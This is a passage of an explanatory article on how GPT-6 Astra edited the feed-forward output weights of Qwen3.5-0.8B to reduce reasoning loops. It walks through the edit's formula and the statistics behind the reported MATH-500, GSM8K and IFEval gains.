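# GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B and its effect on the MATH-500 score

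## The small model, its looping fault and the test

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, had improved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small one from the Chinese company Alibaba, by editing its weights. Weights are the numbers that determine what a neural network does with its input. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) describes how Astra changed about 0.016% of the small model's weights without training it. The small model's score on MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

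"Weight-space programming" is the post's name for what Astra did, which is to read, edit or write another network's weights by reasoning about them. The post contains eight experiments, and Maier (2026) goes through the other seven one by one in *Weight-Space Programming*. In those, Astra mostly worked on much smaller networks. For instance, it read the weights of game-playing networks and of diffusion models (networks that make images out of noise), and wrote players of simple arcade games and 9×9 Go from scratch. In some of those experiments Astra had no tools, only the weights as text, but for the Qwen edit it had a Python session. Willison (2026) argues in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that work with tools and work without them should be treated separately.

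Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same piece of reasoning until it reaches its length limit. The edit made this much rarer, which raised the model's MATH-500 score.

### Inside Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the model, dates the Qwen3.5 family to February 2026 in the model card, the document that accompanies the release. Dataconomy's catalogue entry, *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)*, gives 2 March for this model. The "0.8B" stands for 0.8 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. A compressed copy of about 500 megabytes runs in a browser on TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page for comparing the original model with the edited one. Qwen suggests the model for prototyping, research and further training on narrow tasks. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download the weights, change them and publish the result, so outsiders could both make the edit and check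 it.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 248,000 tokens in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The software that runs the model picks a high-scoring token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

While it computes, the model keeps a running list of 1,024 numbers for each token. This is the residual stream, which Videla, in *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, compares to a shared scratchpad. It passes through 24 layers in turn. Every layer has two blocks, and each block reads the list, computes 1,024 numbers of its own and adds them on:

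new residual stream = old residual stream + what the block writes

The first block, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. (In 18 of its 24 layers, Qwen replaces standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, which needs less computation.) The second, the feed-forward block or MLP, works on one token's list at a time. Both blocks can only add to the stream, not overwrite it, but the numbers they add can be negative.

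Astra's edit is in the feed-forward block, which has 3,584 neurons. Each neuron calculates a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, and different neurons respond strongly to different patterns in the stream. The MLP output matrix converts the 3,584 activations back into 1,024 numbers. It has one column of 1,024 weights for each neuron, or about 3.7 million weights in total. The block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Changing a neuron's column therefore changes what the neuron writes, but not which patterns it responds to.

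A direction is a fixed list of 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. To measure how much of the residual stream lies along a direction, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. For example, with three numbers instead of 1,024, suppose the stream is (2, 1, 3) and the direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The products add up to 0 + 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, so the stream has 3 units along that direction. Subtracting 3 times the direction from the stream leaves (2, −0.8, 0.6), which has 0 − 0.48 + 0.48 = 0 units along the direction. The subtraction doesn't change the part of the stream at right angles to the direction.

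Researchers look for directions along which the stream is large whenever a model does a particular thing, such as repeating itself. This shows only a correlation. To learn whether a direction contributes to the behaviour, they have to alter it and see what the model does. They can subtract it while the model runs or change the weights that write it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which larger Qwen3.5 models edited themselves, supplied a function for changing the weights. It weakens, by a chosen fraction, whatever a given output matrix writes along a given direction. The change applies to every later answer, with no extra computation.

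### Thinking mode and reasoning loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B can reply at once, or it can use thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Users can switch thinking mode on or off, and Qwen leaves it off by default for this model.

Thinking usually helps because the model can use each step it writes down in the next one. But the model can also get caught in a reasoning loop, as in this invented answer to the question of how many even numbers lie between 1 and 99: "The even numbers go from 2 to 98, so there are 49. Wait, let me verify that 98 counts. 98 is less than 99, so it counts, and there are 49. Wait, let me verify that 98 counts. 98 is less than 99, so it counts, and there are 49. Wait, let me verify…" The first sentence reaches the right number, but the model never ends its reasoning or states a final answer. The grading rule that Fan and colleagues use,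 for example, counts such a response as wrong.

Fan and colleagues print a loop in which the 27-billion-weight model from the same family repeats a single sentence 549 times. Such an answer ends when it reaches the token limit, the maximum length allowed by whoever runs the model. Takehi and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens, which Qwen recommends for most queries, though Qwen suggests 81,920 for hard competition problems. According to figures that Maier cites, the software cut off 93% of the original model's MATH-500 answers at the lower limit.

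Qwen had warned in the model card that the 0.8B model in thinking mode is "more prone to entering thinking loops compared to other Qwen3.5 models" and may fail to end its answer, even with the recommended sampling settings (which control how the software picks each token). Qwen advises users to adjust those settings for their own purposes and to watch the output as it arrives so that they can interrupt a loop.

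The benchmark scores in the same card fit the warning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, turning thinking on raises the 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model's score from 61.2% to 78.6% but lowers the 0.8B model's from 52.1% to 44.0%. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the 0.8B model scores 11.9% in thinking mode, when blind guessing would get about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Loops would explain this, though Qwen gives no reason for the figure. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, thinking raises the 0.8B model's score from 29.7% to 42.3%, so the model evidently can use its reasoning when it finishes it.

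In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied looping in several open models, all older than Qwen3.5. They gave the models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if any stretch of 30 words or word pieces appeared in it at least 20 times. With little randomness in the choice of tokens, a 1.5-billion-weight model looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-weight model of the same type. With no randomness, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

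Their explanation is that small models learn some steps of reasoning badly, and the steps that make progress are often the hard ones to learn. For example, at some point in a proof, the training texts might continue with the correct next step 80% of the time and restate a known fact the other 20%. The correct step differs from problem to problem. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps fits the problem, the best it can do is spread the 80% evenly over all five, which gives each 16%. Restating the fact is easy in every case and keeps its 20%, so it becomes the most probable continuation, even though progress was four times as common in the training texts. In general, if the easy move has probability *p* and the model confuses *n* hard moves, each hard move gets (1 − *p*)/*n*, so the easy move is the most probable once *n* is large enough. After restating the fact, the model faces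 the same choice again.

Pipis and colleagues note that the longer a model has been repeating itself, the more confident it becomes in continuing. In TabbyML's recordings of four loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, only 0.4% of the repeated tokens had a probability below 90% in the original model. Four loops is a very small sample, but at such probabilities choosing tokens at random will seldom break the loop.

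Pipis and colleagues found that loops largely disappeared as they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. But the small models' answers remained longer than those of the large ones, and the researchers conclude that raising the temperature is a stopgap that doesn't correct the badly learned steps. It is also unclear whether Astra's edit corrects such steps, since a model can stop looping without getting any better at the step where it got stuck.

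### The three benchmarks

Takehi and colleagues tested the original and the edited model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of instructions.

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, a collection of 12,500 American high-school competition problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. The subjects include algebra, geometry, number theory and probability. Each problem has one final answer, such as a number or a formula. A program grades the model by comparing its final answer with the reference answer and does not assess the reasoning.

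GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, is easier than MATH-500. It contains about 8,500 word problems at primary and early secondary school level, such as working out how many pencils are left after someone buys six boxes and gives some away. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic.

IFEval, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, has roughly 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words, use no commas or mention a keyword three times. Because these tasks have little to do with mathematics, Takehi and colleagues used IFEval to see whether an edit that Astra made to improve mathematics would carry over to a different kind of task. They report that the IFEval score tripled.

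None of the three is hard for a leading model today. DeepSeek's R1 already scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025, which left little room for improvement, and developers have since moved on to much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scores 98% on one of these, FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. Even after the edit, Qwen3.5-0.8B's score of 48.1% on MATH-500 is weak by the standards of late 2026. The result is interesting because of how much the score rose and how Astra raised it.

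A benchmark like MATH-500 gives a model the same zero on a problem whether it reaches a wrong answer or finds the right one but never stops checking it. The original model hit the token limit on 93% of responses, so its 7.9% score mostly reflects how seldom it finished and is a poor guide to how much mathematics it could do if it finished.

### What "without training" means

The usual way to change a model's weights is gradient training. It starts from the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. All these slopes together are the gradient. A program called an optimizer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

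new weight = old weight − step size × slope

and repeats this with fresh examples, thousands or even millions of times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model, usually with far fewer examples. In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward for good answers instead of a text to imitate, but it too normally ends in gradient steps. At no point does anyone need to know what a particular weight is for.

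Takehi and colleagues did not allow Astra to write training loops, which is all that "without training" means here. Astra had to form an idea of what was going wrong inside Qwen3.5-0.8B, decide which weights were involved and work out new values. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that Astra had practice questions and a limited number of test runs of the small model, and that it could try an edit, look at the results and revise it. Examples and feedback therefore shaped the edit, as they would in fine-tuning.

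## What Astra did and which weights it changed

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the Qwen task three times, with budgets that let it run the small model 10, 25 or 50 times. The edit that scored 48.1% came from the attempt with a budget of 50. That attempt is unusually easy to follow because, as Maier notes, the team released every prompt, every reply with a summary of Astra's reasoning, and all the code Astra ran and its output. The edited weights are also public, so outsiders could check descriptions of the edit against them.

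### The prompt, the tools and the budget

Astra's task was to improve Qwen's mathematics. According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026), the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no instructions for fixing it. Astra still had to confirm that Qwen looped on the practice problems, connect the loops to something inside the model and find a change that reduced them.

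Barry (2026) gives the fullest account of the run in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, after going through the logs while looking for a faster way to find such an edit. Astra worked in a Python session where it could measure Qwen's weights, do arithmetic on them and overwrite them, but could not use gradients or training loops. Its practice problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which are separate from the test problems.

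Writing out all 873 million weights as text, as was done in some of the smaller experiments, would have taken billions of tokens. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the summary at the top of the original post blurs the difference between those experiments and the Qwen run. The summary starts with networks that Astra understood "just by looking at the raw weights" and then turns to Qwen with the word "Likewise". Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, adds that human engineers write code to analyse and modify weights all the time. The objection is fair, because the Qwen run tests whether Astra can plan and carry out an investigation with ordinary research tools.

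In this experiment, a "forward pass" means one request to run Qwen on a whole batch, which Franzen reports could contain hundreds of examples. The term normally means one computation through all the layers, which a model needs for every token it generates. If one request produced 200 answers of 5,000 tokens each, Qwen would generate a million tokens and Astra would use one of its 50 passes.

Astra could use a pass on practice problems or on any texts it chose. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses in a separate, similar experiment with Astra and Qwen. In a generation request, Qwen answers a batch of problems, and Astra gets back the answers and their scores. In a teacher-forced request, Astra supplies finished texts that Qwen only reads, and gets back the probability Qwen gave each token and the model's internal activations. In one 50-request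 search from that experiment, Astra made 32 generation requests and 18 teacher-forced ones. Generation shows whether an edit works, but teacher forcing is more useful for finding out what happens inside Qwen, because Astra can choose texts that differ only in what it wants to study.

### A direction from eight short texts

Astra first looked at Qwen's answers to practice problems, and ZhiW reports that this confirmed looping as a critical fault. The original model got about 9% of the practice problems right, close to its score on MATH-500.

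Next, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of reasoning that makes progress and a version that gets stuck in a loop. In an invented example, both texts start with "The train covers 120 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 60 km/h." The productive text continues, "At that speed, 300 km takes 5 hours." The looping text continues, "Let me check: 120 divided by 2 is 60. Let me check: 120 divided by 2 is 60."

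Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at every token, at one layer. It averaged the stream over the looping texts, averaged it over the productive texts, and took the difference. Dividing the difference by its own length gives a direction of length 1:

d = (looping average − productive average) / length of the difference

Suppose the stream had two numbers instead of 1,024, with a productive average of (3, 1) and a looping average of (4.2, 2.6). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so d = (0.6, 0.8). Both texts in a pair are about the same problem, so anything in the stream about trains and speeds appears in both averages and largely cancels, ideally leaving only the effect of the repetition.

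According to Barry, finding the direction took 15 minutes. Eight texts are very little data, so the direction could easily have reflected something else the looping texts had in common, such as more phrases like "let me check". Astra could only check whether it had by changing weights and running the model.

Astra built the direction from short artificial texts, although it had plenty of Qwen's real loops and could have used those. ZhiW's group later compared the two approaches and found the artificial texts substantially more effective. One possible reason is that a real loop comes late in a long, messy answer, so it differs from productive reasoning in many ways besides repetition.

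### Choosing the layers, neurons and strength

All 24 layers write to the residual stream, and any of them could be adding to it along d, so Astra still had to find which weights to change. According to Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Astra next measured which weights contributed to the looping, then reduced them and tested whether that helped. It settled on the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19 (the sixteenth and twentieth layers, since numbering starts at 0). Both layers are among the six with standard attention, but the edit does not change any attention weights.

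Edits elsewhere in the network can also work. Hu and colleagues had Astra search the same model three times for an edit to improve its mathematics. Each time, Astra settled on the MLP output matrix of layer 23, the last layer. All three edits raised the MATH-500 score, one of them by only 5 points. The loops therefore should not be attributed to a single location in the network.

In the original run, Astra tried the change first on every neuron in layers 15 and 19, at several strengths. At strength 1, an edited neuron no longer writes anything along d. At higher strengths, it writes the opposite of what it wrote before. Astra tested each version on a fresh batch of practice problems, with these results in Barry's account:

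| Neurons edited in each layer | Strength | What a neuron writes along d, compared with before | Practice problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | unchanged | about 9% |
| all 3,584 | 1 | nothing | 33% |
| all 3,584 | 2 | the same amount, reversed | 43% |
| all 3,584 | 3 | twice as much, reversed | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | five times as much, reversed | 55% |

Astra also ran a control with a random direction instead of d, and Qwen got 12.5% of the problems right. On a batch of 100 problems, chance typically moves a score near 9% by about three points either way, so the random edit may not have helped at all. This makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance in the right layers is enough to knock a model out of a loop, and it suggests that the eight texts had captured something relevant.

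The differences between the edited versions are less certain than the jump from 9% to 33%. If Astra used batches of 100, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven points, such as the one between 48% and 55%, between two equally good edits. Astra also kept the best version out of many, and the highest of many practice scores is usually partly due to luck.

To choose the 64 neurons, Astra ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they wrote along d on looping text. That amount depends on both how far a neuron's column of weights points along d and how active the neuron is, so a neuron that is inactive during loops contributes little even if its column points strongly along d. Editing only the selected neurons let Astra raise the strength to 6 while leaving the other 3,520 neurons in each layer unchanged.

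Choosing the neurons and strength took most of the search, about 8 hours and 28 forward passes by Barry's count. Astra fixed the edit after about 10 hours and used its last 17 passes to re-test it without changing it. If Astra used its whole budget, it used only five passes before choosing the neurons and strength, including those for first looking at Qwen's answers and measuring the direction.

The full run took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, according to the team's documentation, which Franzen cites. Astra spent 4.7 of those hours waiting for a service outage to end, which leaves 15.6 hours of work. A long search did not guarantee a good result, since the run with 25 passes produced a far weaker edit.

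### The edit as a formula

In the notation of linear algebra, the change that Astra made to each matrix is

W_S := W_S − a d(dᵀW_S)

Here S is the set of chosen neurons, W_S contains their columns of the MLP output matrix, and a is the strength. The product dᵀW_S contains the overlap of each neuron's column with d. Multiplying each overlap by d gives the part of that column that lies along d, and the formula subtracts a times that part.

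For a single neuron with column w, this becomes

new w = w − a × (overlap of w with d) × d

If d is again (0.6, 0.8), a neuron that writes (2, 1) when its activation is 1 has an overlap with d of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With a = 1, the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the neuron then writes (0.8, −0.6). Its overlap with d is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it no longer writes anything along d.

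Astra used a strength of 6, so we subtract six times as much, (7.2, 9.6), and the neuron now writes (−5.2, −8.6). Its overlap with d is now −3.12 − 6.88 = −10, which is −5 times the original 2. In general, an edit of strength a multiplies a neuron's overlap with d by 1 − a. The part of the neuron's output at right angles to d stays the same. Here that part is (0.8, −0.6), and adding −10 times d to it gives (−5.2, −8.6).

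The weakening function from Fan and colleagues corresponds to values of a between 0 and 1, but Astra went well beyond that range. Its final edit reverses the sign of each chosen neuron's contribution and makes it five times as large. Maier writes that Astra "subtracted" the direction, and Franzen writes of its "removal", but those words fit only a strength of 1.

Anyone who has both versions of the weights can check this. In the toy case, the edited column minus the original is (−7.2, −9.6). Scaling that to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) with its sign flipped. The sign doesn't matter because d appears twice in the formula. The change is 12 units long and the original overlap was 2, so the strength was 12 / 2 = 6. If the formula is right, every edited column should give the same direction, up to sign, and the same strength.

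*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compared the public edited model with the original. Only two matrices differ, the MLP output matrices of layers 15 and 19, with 64 columns changed in each. In each matrix, a single direction accounts for the whole change to within 0.2–0.3%, and the strength is 6. The released weights therefore match the formula.

The edit's directions in layers 15 and 19 are similar but not identical, so the formula needs a separate d for each layer. Syed measured an overlap of 0.85 between them, ignoring the sign, while identical directions would have an overlap of 1. The difference is an angle of about 32 degrees, much too large to be a rounding error. The similarity is also too strong to be a coincidence, since random directions with 1,024 numbers seldom overlap by more than 0.08. Barry simplifies this to one direction u for the whole edit, and Syed also calls the two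 directions the same apart from the sign. Astra may have applied the same method separately at each layer, where the residual stream would differ slightly.

### Where 131,072 comes from

Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, and Astra edited 64 neurons in each of two layers:

64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072

When Syed compared the files, only 130,188 of these weights had a different value. Rounding almost certainly erased the changes to the other 884. The released model stores its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that amount disappears when the weight is saved.

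Astra changed 131,072 weights. That is 0.016% of the model's nominal 800 million weights, 0.015% of the 873 million that Syed counts, or 0.017% of the roughly 752 million that belong to the language model itself. Hugging Face rounds the size up to 0.9 billion on the page for the released edited model, RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming*.

The previous versions of the edit changed every neuron in the two layers, which affected about 7.3 million weights, or 0.8% of the model. Those versions already got up to 48% of the practice problems right. Astra then restricted the edit to 64 neurons per layer, which cut the number of changed weights by a factor of 56.

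The edit is simpler than the count of 131,072 changed weights suggests. According to ZhiW, Astra wrote a short program that changes parts of the matrices, so it did not have to choose each value individually. For each layer, the program takes the direction, the list of 64 neurons and the strength, and calculates the 65,536 new weights from these and the old ones. The direction comes from averages over eight short texts. Astra chose what to write in those texts, where to intervene, how to rank the neurons and how strong to make the edit.

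### The edited neurons during a loop

How much the edited neurons write still depends on how active they are at each token. If they would together have written 0.1 along d at one token and 0.04 at another, they write −0.5 and −0.2 after the edit. The push away from d is therefore strongest at the tokens where they would have written the most along d.

TabbyML found that this push was about two to four times as large inside its four recorded loops as in the rest of the same answers. Syed found a smaller difference, with the neurons' output along d about 40–56% larger in looping answers than in answers that finished. The two measurements are compatible because a looping answer usually starts with normal reasoning, which lowers its average. Both imply that the edit also acts on text without loops, only more weakly.

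Syed also measured how much of the residual stream lies along d while Qwen processes looping text. At layer 15, the component along d fell from 21% of the stream's length in the original model to 6.5% in the edited one. At layer 19, it fell from 24% to 10%. The stream still has a small positive component along d even though the 64 neurons in each layer now write strongly against it, so other parts of the network must be writing along d as well. Reversing the neurons may have worked better than silencing them because reversed neurons can cancel some of what those other parts add.

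The edit in layer 15 also affects the chosen neurons in layer 19. When TabbyML ran the edited model over the text of the recorded loops, those neurons were only about half as active as in the original model. The layer 15 edit must be the cause because it changes the input to layer 19, whereas the layer 19 edit changes only the neurons' output.

The repetition became less certain. In the edited model, 15.9% of the tokens in the recorded loops had a probability below 90%, up from 0.4% before the edit. Even a small chance of leaving the loop at each token adds up. With a 1% chance per token, a model would still be in the loop after 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. TabbyML cautions that this is a correlation, not proof.

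### What the logs record and what Astra reported

Astra's code, its output, Qwen's answers and the weights are the part of the logs that records what happened. People can rerun the code, regrade the answers and, as Syed did, compare the weights. Maier cites an audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns across the eight experiments, which confirmed that Astra had only the tools that each experiment allowed. A Hugging Face engineer has also rebuilt the edited model from the logs.

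The summaries of Astra's reasoning and its notes to itself are Astra's own account of why it did these things. A summary can make a lucky guess look like a deduction, or leave out the idea that mattered, so Maier counts such explanations among the weaker evidence in the post.

The main steps of the Qwen run don't depend on Astra's account. The random direction did much worse, so the direction mattered. TabbyML and Syed both measured the chosen neurons and found them more active in loops.

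It is harder to judge Takehi and colleagues' claim that Astra "identifies an issue in its weights" that causes the loops. The best evidence for it is the version with strength 1, which only stopped layers 15 and 19 from writing along d. This raised the practice score from about 9% to 33%, so what those layers write along d probably helps keep the loops going. The remaining gain, up to 55%, came from versions that made neurons write in the opposite direction. Those versions would work even if the loops started elsewhere and the neurons were only a convenient place to counteract them.

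## How the authors measured the gain

Luck may have inflated the practice score of 55%, so Takehi and colleagues tested the edit on problems that had not been used in the search. They used GSM8K's test set, MATH-500 (drawn from the test portion of MATH), and IFEval, which Astra had not practised on at all.

### The before-and-after test

The original and the edited model answered the same problems in thinking mode, with the same sampling settings and a token limit of 32,768. Only two matrices differ between the models, so apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from the edit. Barry and Maier report these results:

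| | Original model | Edited model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% | +40.2 |
| GSM8K, correct | 13.8% | 67.1% | +53.3 |
| IFEval, instructions followed | 21.0% | 62.3% | +41.3 |
| MATH-500, answers at the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% | −59.9 |

The edited model's practice score of 55% is consistent with its test scores of 48.1% and 67.1%. The practice problems were a mixture of GSM8K and MATH, so we would expect the practice score to fall between the two test scores. If Astra had picked an edit that happened to suit its practice batches, the test scores would have been noticeably lower.

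The sixfold gain usually cited in headlines is 48.1 divided by 7.9. The ratio is large mainly because the starting score was very low. On GSM8K, the score rose by more points but only about fivefold, because the original model started higher, at 13.8%.

Using the same settings for both models is fair, but those settings also determine how often the original model loops, and so how low it scores. On IFEval, for example, Takehi and colleagues measured 21.0% for the original model, while Qwen's model card gives 44.0% in thinking mode. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since IFEval can be scored strictly or leniently, and by whole prompts or by single instructions. The rest probably comes from the sampling settings and the token limit. Measured from Qwen's 44.0%, the edited model's 62.3% would be a gain of 18 points instead of 41, although scores from two different set-ups can't be compared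 exactly.

### How precise the scores are

Because of the randomness in sampling, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The 500 problems are also only a sample of all the competition problems one might ask. The standard error is the usual estimate of how far a score typically lies from the one that unlimited testing would give. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* problems, with one answer each, it is

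standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the edited model's MATH-500 score is √(0.481 × 0.519 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, and the original model's is 1.2 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.5 points, so the measured gain of 40.2 points is about 16 times its standard error. The true gain from this edit could be 36 or 44 points, but chance in the scoring could not have produced a gain this large.

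The scores are probably somewhat more precise than this, because Takehi and colleagues must have averaged over more than one answer per problem. With one answer to each of 500 problems, every score would be a multiple of 0.2%, but 7.9% of 500 is 39.5 problems and 48.1% is 240.5. Two answers per problem would be enough to produce these scores, with 79 and 481 correct answers out of 1,000. Extra answers reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not the effect of which problems happen to be in the test.

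Barry also tested both models. On MATH-500, the original model scored 7.0% and the edited one 50.9%. The scores were 14.1% and 68.2% on GSM8K, and 22.9% and 61.9% on IFEval. All six are within three points of the figures from Takehi and colleagues, which gives a practical idea of the noise.

### Correct answers that never finished

The token limit cut off 93.0% of the original model's MATH-500 answers, so only 7.0% finished. The grader marked 7.9% correct. Even if every finished answer was right, another 0.9% of all answers must have been cut off but still marked correct. Rounding can't explain the gap, because it shifts each figure by at most 0.05 points. At least one in nine of the original model's correct answers was therefore cut off. Barry writes that the cut-off answers ended "without ever reaching an answer", which cannot be true of all of them.

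A cut-off answer could earn credit in two ways. Language models usually put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and many grading programs accept the last box anywhere in the text. The model may have boxed an answer in the middle of its reasoning and then kept checking until it ran out of tokens, or it may have finished reasoning, stated its answer properly and then begun to repeat itself. Either way, the grader must have been more lenient than the one Fan and colleagues used, which gives no credit for an answer that never finishes.

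A stricter rule would hardly change the original model's score, which would be at most 7.0% instead of 7.9%. It could change the edited model's score more, because a third of that model's answers still hit the limit and some of those may contain a correct boxed answer. Regrading the answers in the released logs would show how much the score changes.

The limit rate also measures looping only approximately. It includes long answers that are still making progress at token 32,768 and leaves out answers that loop for 10,000 tokens and then recover. This error is probably small for the original model, but it may be larger for the edited model, which could be using many of its tokens on real attempts at hard problems.

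### Accuracy among the finished answers

After the edit, 66.9% of the answers finished. If all the correct answers were among them, the edited model was right in 48.1 / 66.9 = 72% of its finished answers. This is an upper limit, because some cut-off answers may also have earned credit. In the original model, between about 1% and 8.5% of cut-off answers did. If the rate was similar after the edit, cut-off answers contributed 0.3 to 2.8 points to the edited model's score, and 68% to 71% of its finished answers were correct.

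Comparing the two models' accuracy among their finished answers would mislead us about whether the edit also improved the mathematics, because the models finish different problems. Pipis and colleagues found that a small model looped far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. The few answers that the original Qwen finished are therefore probably to easy problems, and the edited model's finished answers include many harder ones. The published percentages also don't determine the original model's accuracy among its finished answers, which could be anything up to 100%.

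Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard problems. Whenever the model finishes, it gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, both before and after the edit. Unfinished answers earn nothing. Only the number of finished answers changes:

| Invented example | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems finished | 9 | 40 |
| Hard problems finished | 1 | 30 |
| Expected correct answers, out of 100 problems | 8.5 | 48 |
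| Accuracy among finished answers | 85% | 69% |

After the edit, the model's total score rose from 8.5% to 48%, and the model is exactly as good at each kind of problem as it was before. The fall in accuracy among finished answers, from 85% to 69%, therefore doesn't mean that the edit damaged the model's mathematical ability.

I chose these numbers to come out near the real ones, and it wasn't difficult.

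The real scores are therefore consistent with an edit that let the model finish more often without changing its mathematical ability, but also with a modest gain or loss in that ability. A better check would use only problems that both models finish, but the original model finished so few answers that this would leave the equivalent of about 35 problems.

Takehi and colleagues distinguish between fixing loops and making the model better at mathematics. Barry paraphrases them as saying that editing the weights could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not add one the model lacked. Their evidence includes Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops and that Astra could barely improve. The summary of their post is easier to misread because it describes the task as making Qwen "better at math" and then gives the rise in the MATH-500 score.

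Outside researchers Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, also attribute the gain to the model no longer looping, not to better mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which the original model scored 44–52% with thinking off, which suggests that it already had much of the ability. The edit is still a large practical improvement for someone who needs thinking mode at these settings.

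### Three budgets, one run each

Maier also gives results for budgets under 50 passes. With 25 passes, Astra's edit raised MATH-500 only to 14.1% and IFEval to 39.9%. The edit made with 10 passes did better on IFEval, scoring 49.0%.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain that reversal. IFEval has roughly 500 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points, and the gap is nine. The edit from the 25-pass run therefore seems to be worse at IFEval than the one from the 10-pass run. But Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once with each budget, so the result doesn't show that Astra generally does worse with 25 passes than with 10. A second run with 25 passes might have produced a much better edit.

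The scores are therefore uncertain in two ways. Sampling error is the uncertainty about how good a particular edit is, and more test answers reduce it. Variation between runs is the uncertainty about which edit Astra will find next time. If Takehi and colleagues had collected a hundred answers to every problem, they would know this edit's score almost exactly, but they would have learned nothing more about what another run would produce.

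Goworek and colleagues measured how much Astra's runs vary on another task from the post. They asked Astra three times to write a network that plays the arcade game Breakout, and the networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Takehi and colleagues had reported 517 from a single run. A run like the third would have given them a score 40% lower. On another game, Seaquest, Goworek and colleagues got 26, about half the original 53.

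Astra wrote those networks in one reply. In the Qwen run, it could drop an edit that failed a test, which should prevent some bad outcomes. But it also made many more decisions in that run, and choosing different texts, layers or neurons early on could have led it to a different edit.

The nearest evidence is a table of trial edits by Hu and colleagues, which shows how much the score can depend on the strength of an edit. The unedited model solved 7 of 48 practice questions. Changing one column of weights at strength 1 raised this to 28, but the same change gave 22 at half the strength and 18 at twice the strength.

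With only 48 questions, a score of 28 has a standard error of about seven percentage points, or more than three questions. With another edit in the table, the model solved 25, and one batch is not enough to tell which of the two edits was better. Astra chose between edits by such scores, so luck in the practice batches can lead two runs to different edits even if both start from the same idea. To guard against this, *Self-WSP* (2026), in which Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, tests each edit on two separate practice batches and keeps it only if the model solves enough additional questions overall and does no worse on either batch.

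One run shows that a good edit exists and that Astra can find it within 50 passes. It is weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed, and doesn't rule out a success rate as low as one run in 20. All three searches by Hu and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score, which makes it more likely that Astra usually finds some improvement, but the size of the improvement seems to vary a lot.

The effect of the budget is even less certain. More passes very likely help at least a little, because they let Astra test more edits. But if the budget made no difference and exactly one of the three runs happened to find a strong edit, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the run with 50 passes. To separate the effect of the budget from luck, Takehi and colleagues would have to repeat the search several times at each budget, with each run taking up to 20 hours.

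## Independent re-runs with other settings

The edited weights and the evaluation code are public, so testing the finished edit takes much less work than repeating Astra's search. Several people have run the test, and those who kept the original evaluation settings got much the same gain. But the unedited model also reaches a similar score when thinking mode is off.

### Re-runs with the authors' settings

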